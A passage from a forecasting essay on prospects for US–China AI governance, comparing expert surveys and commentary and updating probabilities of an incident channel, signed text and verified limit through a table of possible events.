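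Expert surveys are harder to compare because they rarely ask for a probability by a date. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a Council on Foreign Relations survey that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. The largest group thought a US–China agreement was the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral one, but this doesn't mean they expected Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement. A shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, calls such a deal "a dim prospect". The survey also mostly reflects North American respondents, who made up 84 per cent of the sample, compared with 3 per cent from East Asia and the Pacific.

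Commentators mostly expected little from the September summit. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) told readers to "expect little agreement". *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) called a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also warned, in the rest of its title, against counting them out. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit ended, reported no formal AI agreement, only plans for an incident line. Campbell's forecast looks the best of these, but words like "little" are hard to score, because a summit that produced a dialogue and an unfinished channel could count for or against nearly all of these forecasts.

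### Events that should change the estimates

Forecasts are easier to update consistently when they are expressed as odds. A 60 per cent chance of a working channel is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose the dialogue's second session fails to take place by the end of June 2027, and that this is half as likely if the channel will eventually work as if it won't. The odds halve to 0.75 to 1, or 43 per cent. The same halving lowers the probability of a signed text from 20 to 11 per cent and that of a verified limit from 2 to 1 per cent.

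The table gives the forecast after each event considered alone. The figures are based on assumed ratios like that one, except for the two results worked out below the table.

| Event | Working channel | Signed text | Verified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in early December 2026 | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Both governments confirm a second session by the end of March 2027 | 65% | 23% | 2% |
| No second session by the end of June 2027 | 43% | 11% | 1% |
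| Both name the offices that will answer the channel | 85% | 22% | 2% |
| China confirms the understanding on military operations | 60% | 27% | 2% |
| The trade truce lapses in January and tariffs return | 43% | 11% | 1% |
| China suspends government contacts for a year over Taiwan | 38% | 8% | 1% |
| Both governments acknowledge a serious AI accident | 75% | 33% | 4% |
| Formal talks on an AI limit open by mid-2027 | 70% | 30% | 12% |

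A suspension over Taiwan would lower the forecast substantially because it would use up time. Losing 12 of the 24 months reduces the formula's result for the channel from 66 per cent to 42, and scaling the 60 per cent forecast in the same proportion gives 38. A year is a realistic length, since the breaks after Belgrade and Pelosi's visit lasted about eight and 16 months. The forecast should also fall to about 38 per cent if 2027 ends with no working channel, even without bad news, because 12 months will have been used up.

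The start of formal talks on a limit would be the most informative event for the third question. If talks started with 18 months left, the same 90 and 10 per cent weights as before would give about a 17 per cent chance of finishing in time, and multiplying by 0.7 to allow for talks that fail would lower the forecast to 12 per cent. A public proposal from one side would raise the forecast much less, perhaps from 2 per cent to 3, because governments often propose limits that they expect the other side to refuse.

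The effect of an accident is the least certain. More than 70 per cent of respondents in Brandt and Segal's survey thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9 per cent expected it to have minimal effect. The summary describes an accident as the most likely trigger for change, which goes further than the question respondents answered. The effect would depend largely on whom the two governments blamed. If a criminal group used a stolen model to shut down hospitals in both countries, the figures in the table might be too cautious. If Washington thought the Chinese military was responsible, the channel would be more useful but much less likely to open. In the same survey, 53 per cent of respondents expected a US–China conflict to fragment governance further.
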